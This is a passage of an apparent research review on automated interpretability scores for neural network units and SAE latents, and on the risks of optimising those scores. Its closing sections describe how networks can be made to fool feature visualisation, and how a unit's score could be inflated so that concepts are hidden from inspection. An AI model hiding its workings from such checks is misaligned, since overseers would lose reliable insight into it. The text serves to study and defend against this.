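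An automated score found a clearer difference between SAEs and transcoders. An SAE reconstructs a layer's output from that same output, while a transcoder predicts the output from the layer's input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, also introduced the skip transcoder:

f(**x**) = W₂ TopK(W₁**x** + **b**₁) + W_skip **x** + **b**₂

TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The added term, W_skip **x**, captures the part of the layer's behaviour that is linear in its input, so the latents don't need to model it. The table compares SAEs and skip transcoders with the same number of latents, 32 of which are active at a time.

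| Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.28 → 0.47 | 70.2% → 80.9% | 74.6% → 86.4% | 1.10% → 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.51 | 72.7% → 83.8% | 78.4% → 89.5% | 0.49% → 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.34 → 0.44 | 71.7% → 79.4% | 77.2% → 85.7% | 1.50% → 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.35 → 0.44 | 75.8% → 79.6% | 80.5% → 84.6% | 1.60% → 0.53% |

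The fuzzing and detection scores are averages over 500 latents. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across latents, the standard error of a difference is about 1 point, so even the smallest gap, 3.8 points, is unlikely to be due to the choice of latents. The skip transcoder does better on all three scores in every model, but when van der Ben and colleagues compared SAE designs, which design did better depended on the score.

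A transcoder without the added term scored 85.4% on fuzzing in Pythia-160M. Most of the gain in interpretability therefore comes from predicting the output from the input, while the added term mainly reduces the loss.

Part of this gain could come from latents for single words. These are probably easier to find in the residual stream, where a transcoder reads its input, and they score well even in networks with random weights. Training both kinds of dictionary on such a network would show how much of the gain depends on what the original network learned.

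### Following features across checkpoints

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that most interpretability research treats a trained model as fixed. However, public models such as Pythia now come with checkpoints from throughout training. The main difficulty in comparing checkpoints is deciding whether a latent at one is the same as a latent at another.

Using one SAE throughout training doesn't solve this. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied dictionaries to the matrix that converts Pythia-160M's internal activity into token scores. A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate dictionaries for 32 checkpoints fitted better, but latent 500 in one was unrelated to latent 500 in the next. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trained a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. Researchers can compare these dictionaries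 as wholes but can't follow individual latents from one to the next.

SAEs trained separately on the same network can learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. In a study of how a network changes during training, the other 70% could look like features that had disappeared and been replaced.

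Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then paired latents whose activations on the same 20,000 tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. A latent without a partner at the previous checkpoint counted as newly born. The birth rate per step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and about tenfold after that.

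Some of this fall could come from the matching. If every comparison between checkpoints produced the same number of false births, the rate per step would fall ninefold after the first interval, because the next interval is nine times as long (9,000 steps), and then about fourfold over the rest of training. The reported falls are larger, so the slowdown is probably real but may be exaggerated.

Stecher and colleagues also found about 50 features in each model that lasted through most of training. In Pythia-160M, 73% of them were present by step 1,000, when the model still predicted text poorly. Switching off these features together raised Pythia-410M's loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for a similar number of shorter-lived ones. In Pythia-160M the figures were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping confidence intervals. The lasting features tended to be active on many tokens, which may also make them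 easier to match between SAEs. About a third were already weakly active before training, so the model did not necessarily learn every feature that appears early.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids matching features between checkpoints by using crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for two or three checkpoints. Features in Pythia developed from detectors of particular tokens into detectors of broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. This resembles the move from simple to complex detectors that Zimmermann and colleagues proposed for image models.

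*TopK Language Models* (2025) instead builds sparsity into the language model, so researchers can follow the same neuron throughout training. The lowest token entropies fell during training, so the most specialised neurons came to respond to fewer different tokens. One neuron, for example, became selective for "work". This is compatible with the crosscoder result, since some neurons can narrow while other features broaden.

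A single training run may also be too little to identify why a metric changed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tracked four interpretability measures while training Steerling-8B, a model designed to use concepts that people can inspect. A penalty for overlapping concepts stayed near zero for the first two-thirds of training, then rose sharply. Throughout training, the developers gradually hid more of the text and gave the model less help with unknown concepts, both at a constant rate. No analysis of this run could therefore separate the effects of the two changes, but a second run with only one of them could.

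### How to plan a study

Researchers need several training runs for each design, because scoring more units can't make up for having only one run. Suppose a design's average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. With one run each, the difference between two designs has a standard error of 0.014, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 0.006, and the same gap is more than three standard errors. Studies of SAE latents also need at least two SAEs with different starting weights at some checkpoints. Any latent births and deaths that appear between SAEs trained on the same checkpoint are false, and researchers can count them to estimate how many false ones to expect between different checkpoints.

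Checkpoints should be closest together at the start, when the network changes fastest. For an image network, researchers could save copies after 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the first epoch, and then at wider intervals. They should use the same scorer and test settings for every checkpoint.

An untrained network may not be enough as a random control. Heap and colleagues found that networks with re-randomised weights resembled the trained network more closely than the untrained one did, possibly because weights change in size during training. A better control is to re-randomise the weights in the same way at a few checkpoints and score the resulting networks. In a design study, each design needs its own control, because a new architecture could raise scores even with random weights.

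Human ratings are most useful where the automated curve changes direction. In a study like the ResNet-50 one, people could rate 140 units from each of three stages: the end of the first epoch, the middle of training and the end of training. This would cost about $1,500 and would probably detect a difference of 5 points between any two stages. The units should come from several runs, and raters should not know which stage they are seeing. If the human scores fell less than the MIS did, part of the decline in MIS would come from the metric itself.

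## Using a score as something to optimise

Once researchers can compute a score thousands of times, they can use it as a target. They can search for the explanation that scores highest, train a language model to write high-scoring explanations, or train the network itself so that its units score higher. Zimmermann and colleagues had this last use in mind for the MIS, and their 2024 paper opens with the remark that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". Training the network is the riskiest of these uses, because training it to raise a flawed score can change how it works, while a flawed search produces a misleading explanation but leaves the network unchanged.

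### Picking the best of many explanations

In 2023, OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revising the explanation to fit the neuron's activations on them. A simpler method, best-of-*k*, is to write *k* explanations and keep the one with the highest score. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) used it for Transluce's descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model wrote 25 explanations for each pole of each neuron, and a simulator scored them on 25 other passages, 20 with strong activations and five random. Selection helped with one neuron, for which five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The highest-scoring explanation listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the others included vague phrases about technical terms.

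As when researchers pick the top latents, some of the winner's lead is usually luck. Suppose the true scores of a neuron's explanations have a standard deviation of τ, and measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the highest of *k* measured scores will on average be c√(τ² + σ²) above the mean, where c is 1.16 for five explanations, 1.97 for 25 and 2.25 for 50. Only a fraction of that lead equal to the ICC, τ²/(τ² + σ²), is real, so the winning score is too high by

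c × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Suppose the true quality of 25 explanations varies with a standard deviation of τ = 0.10, and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.05. The highest-scoring one is expected to score about 0.22 above average, of which 0.18 is real and 0.04 is luck. If all the explanations were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still be expected to score about 0.10 above average.

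Scoring the winner again on fresh passages removes this bias. When Choi and colleagues did so for 100 neurons, the old and new scores differed by only 0.04 on average. Most of their published scores still come from the passages used for selection, because rescoring every winner would have taken 116 GPU hours. At their reported prices, that would have cost about $210, or 1% of the $21,000 they spent on the whole database.

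Scoring on new passages doesn't correct for bias in the simulator. If the simulator gives higher scores to lists of example words than to equally accurate sentences, best-of-*k* will tend to select lists, and they will again get higher scores on the new passages.

### Training a model to write explanations

A model that learned to write good explanations sooner would not need to write 25 for every unit. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. The original model needed about 150 attempts to match the score that the fine-tuned model reached with 50. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the fine-tuned model's best explanations, and it did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

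The human expert's descriptions scored 0.55, compared with 0.61 for the automated ones. Like the model, the expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, but the expert tried about three descriptions per neuron and the model tried 25. The simulator may also have been biased towards the model's descriptions, because Choi and colleagues had trained it on explanations from a similar model. They therefore repeated the comparison with a Llama 3.1 70B simulator that they had not fine-tuned, and the automated descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. The automated descriptions scored about 10% higher with both simulators, so this bias probably explains little of the difference. Choi and colleagues still warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that people can't follow.

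He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained explainers with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters using a reward taken from the network's activations. Their explainer reads no passages. It receives a latent's direction, added to its own internal activity, and writes an explanation. It first learns from existing explanations on Neuronpedia. Then, for each latent:

1. The explainer writes six explanations.
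2. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each explanation.
3. The explanation's reward is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces.
4. The explanation with the highest reward forms a pair with one that scored clearly lower.

He et al. then updated the explainer with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. They ran two rounds of this.

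The table averages their results over six layers, with 300 new latents in each. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from an explanation that raise the latent to at least half its recorded maximum. Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced the input and output tests. In the human check, three people each read explanations of 50 latents and picked which of two texts activated each latent, so guessing would score 25. Activation Oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations.

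| Source of explanations | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test | Human check, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 23.4% | 49.7% | 60.2% | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia, default (GPT-4o-mini) | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 31.00 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% | 37.33 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% | 40.67 |
| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 43.67 |

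The explainer's explanations scored 21, 16 and 8 points higher on the three automated tests than the default Neuronpedia explanations it had learned from. The gain was largest on the test most like the reward, which suggests that part of it is specific to the reward. But scores also rose on the output test, which measures something the reward doesn't. He and colleagues also checked how often very different latents received very similar explanations, and found that the rate fell from 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default explanations to 3.7% with the explainer's.

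People did much better with SAEExplainer's explanations than with the default ones, and a gap of nearly 13 cases in 50 is unlikely to be chance. SAEExplainer led Claude by only three cases, with a standard error of roughly two to four, so the human check doesn't show which of the two is better.

An explanation can get the full reward even if it is too broad or too narrow, as the invented "court" latent shows. Suppose each text written for the broad explanation, "the word 'court'", has a 20% chance of being about tennis. At least one of four texts will be about tennis 59% of the time, and the explanation will then get the full reward even if the other three are about law. An explanation that mentions only tennis gets the full reward every time, although it leaves out basketball.

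When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate explanations per latent from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They concluded that optimising strictly for the highest activation makes explanations lose some of the latent's broader meaning, and settled on six candidates. The changes were fairly small, but they are direct evidence that harder optimisation can improve one score while making another worse.

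One SAEExplainer explanation concerns the programming language Dart. A sentence written from it raised the latent's activation to 135.5, although the highest activation on record was 80.6. He et al. take this as evidence that the explanation is better than the data it came from. But the sentence contains five Dart terms in 22 words, so it may be an unnaturally strong trigger that provides little evidence about how the latent responds to ordinary text.

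Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models only to reproduce Neuronpedia explanations that had passed a quality filter, with no activation reward. Their best 27-billion-parameter model agreed with the reference explanation for 56% of new latents in a strictly filtered sample. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. Agreement also can't show that a trained explainer is better than its references, because any improvement would count as a disagreement.

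### Training the network itself

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an automated measure could be used to make networks more interpretable, and in 2024 they called for a differentiable approximation of the MIS. The MIS itself is hard to train on because training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and a tiny change usually leaves the MIS the same. The score depends on the weights only through which photographs rank highest and lowest, so it stays constant until two photographs swap places, and then it jumps.

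One solution is to replace the fixed set of top photographs with a weighted average over many. If aᵢ is the unit's activation on photograph *i*, the weights could be

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/T)

With activations of 3, 2 and 0 and T = 1, the weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and they change smoothly with the activations. Training would then minimise the usual loss minus λ times the smoothed score, where a larger λ risks more accuracy for the sake of interpretability.

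The number of photographs is a harder problem. The MIS takes its references from the top 180 of 1.28 million, or 0.014%. A training step might use 256 photographs, and the nine with the strongest activations would be the top 3.5%. Storing activations from earlier steps would give a larger pool, but stored activations go out of date as the weights change. The network would therefore be training on a noticeably different score from the one that people's ratings support.

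The attempts from 2025 and 2026 discussed here optimise simpler quantities. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests a penalty on the total activation in a late layer. The penalty is easy to differentiate and is meant to reduce polysemanticity. However, sparsity did not predict Zimmermann and colleagues' human ratings.

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) changes the loss so that the weights for each class move towards a typical example of that class. On handwritten digits, the weights came to look like the digits, and accuracy was 92.49%, compared with 92.50% for the standard loss. The network had only one layer, so this is little evidence of how much accuracy a deep network would lose.

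Other researchers have added a term to the loss for models with built-in explanations. Some of these models predict a label from named concepts but also use other information that comes through a side channel. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without that channel. A larger penalty makes the concepts explain the prediction better but limits how much the extra information can help. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) rewards a model when its explanations match its behaviour, and finds that accuracy and the quality of explanations tended to improve together.

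*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closest to the units in a large network. It constrains a model by placing SAEs in its layers; the model handles both images and text. With SAEs in the first five layers, benchmark results stayed close to those of the unconstrained model. They were slightly worse when the language model inside was Gemma 2 2B and better when it was a Llama-based model.

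*Capability ≠ Interpretability* suggests another target, features whose activations are concentrated in one part of the image. Across its six image networks, people understood features better when the activations were more concentrated, and interpretability did not correlate with performance. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6 for how well people could locate a feature, compared with 71 for its predecessor DINOv2. This is encouraging, but the ordinary supervised network of similar size scored 86, and results from six networks can't show that making features more local would make them easier to understand.

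Researchers can optimise a score that isn't differentiable by searching over designs. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the code of models that make predictions from tables of data. The agents tried to improve both accuracy and an interpretability score, which measured how well GPT-4o could answer questions about a model from its printed description. One resulting model was nearly as accurate as the best existing model and scored 0.71 on interpretability, compared with 0.17 for the existing one. Singh and colleagues want models that AI agents can understand, so these scores don't show that people would find the models clear.

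### When a score stops tracking understanding

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that an explanation can differ greatly from what a unit does. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images of feature visualisation. In one example, a unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but during feature visualisation the circuit switches to another signal and the resulting picture shows a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer reduced accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, a different method made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical pictures without changing accuracy.

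Geirhos and colleagues built these networks by hand, so the experiment shows that accuracy can't be relied on to reveal such tricks, but not that training would produce them. They also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images largely along different paths from photographs, so synthetic images can be a poor guide to how a network processes photographs even when nobody has tampered with it.

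The doughnut trick would lower a unit's MIS, because doughnut references don't help anyone pick out a photograph of feathers. A different trick would raise it. Suppose a unit's activation *u* lies between 0 and 1 and follows no pattern that people can see. Training could add 10 to it whenever the photograph shows a clear blue sky. If at least 200 photographs show one, all the unit's strongest references and queries are skies, and its MIS is probably close to 1. The next layer can cap the activation at 1, which recovers *u* exactly on all the remaining photographs, so the network works almost as before. The unit is no easier to understand, despite its higher MIS.

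Elhage and colleagues suspected a milder version of this in their SoLU models, where concepts may have been hidden in small activations. Those models were not trained on an interpretability score, and training on one would add pressure to hide concepts.

The MIS agreed with people's ratings when Zimmermann and colleagues tested its highest-scoring units, but those units came from networks trained only to classify images. Training on the score would search a far larger range of possible units, including ones like the sky detector that ordinary training does not favour.

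### Safeguards

One safeguard is to keep a second metric out of training, as He and colleagues did with the output test. The second metric helps most if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Two simulators that are both given mostly strong activations could miss the same problem. The harder version of the MIS, with queries from the 98th percentile, would expose the sky detector as long as fewer than 2% of photographs show clear blue skies. Researchers also have to avoid using the second metric to choose which training run to keep, or they will be optimising for it too.

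Fresh test items protect against luck and memorised answers. Singh and colleagues let their agents see 43 of 200 interpretability tests and held back the other 157 to check that models had not just memorised the answers. But fresh items of the same kind would not expose the sky detector, because any new set of the photographs that activate it most strongly would also show skies.

Human ratings are the most direct check, but they need a task with right answers. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, although its features were among the hardest to understand. The task also needs queries from the ordinary range of activations, because in the standard two-image task people would recognise the skies as easily as the image-similarity model does.

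One option is to replace these raters with another model. Oikarinen found that using SigLIP alone to check explanations gave only about 15% more error than using people. However, the networks in that test had not been trained to do well on such a check, so the figure may not hold for a network that had been.

A direct test would be to train two versions of a network, one with the interpretability term and one without, and have people rate 140 random units from each, for about $1,000. If the MIS rose by 10 points but people's accuracy didn't change, training would have raised the score without making the network easier to understand.
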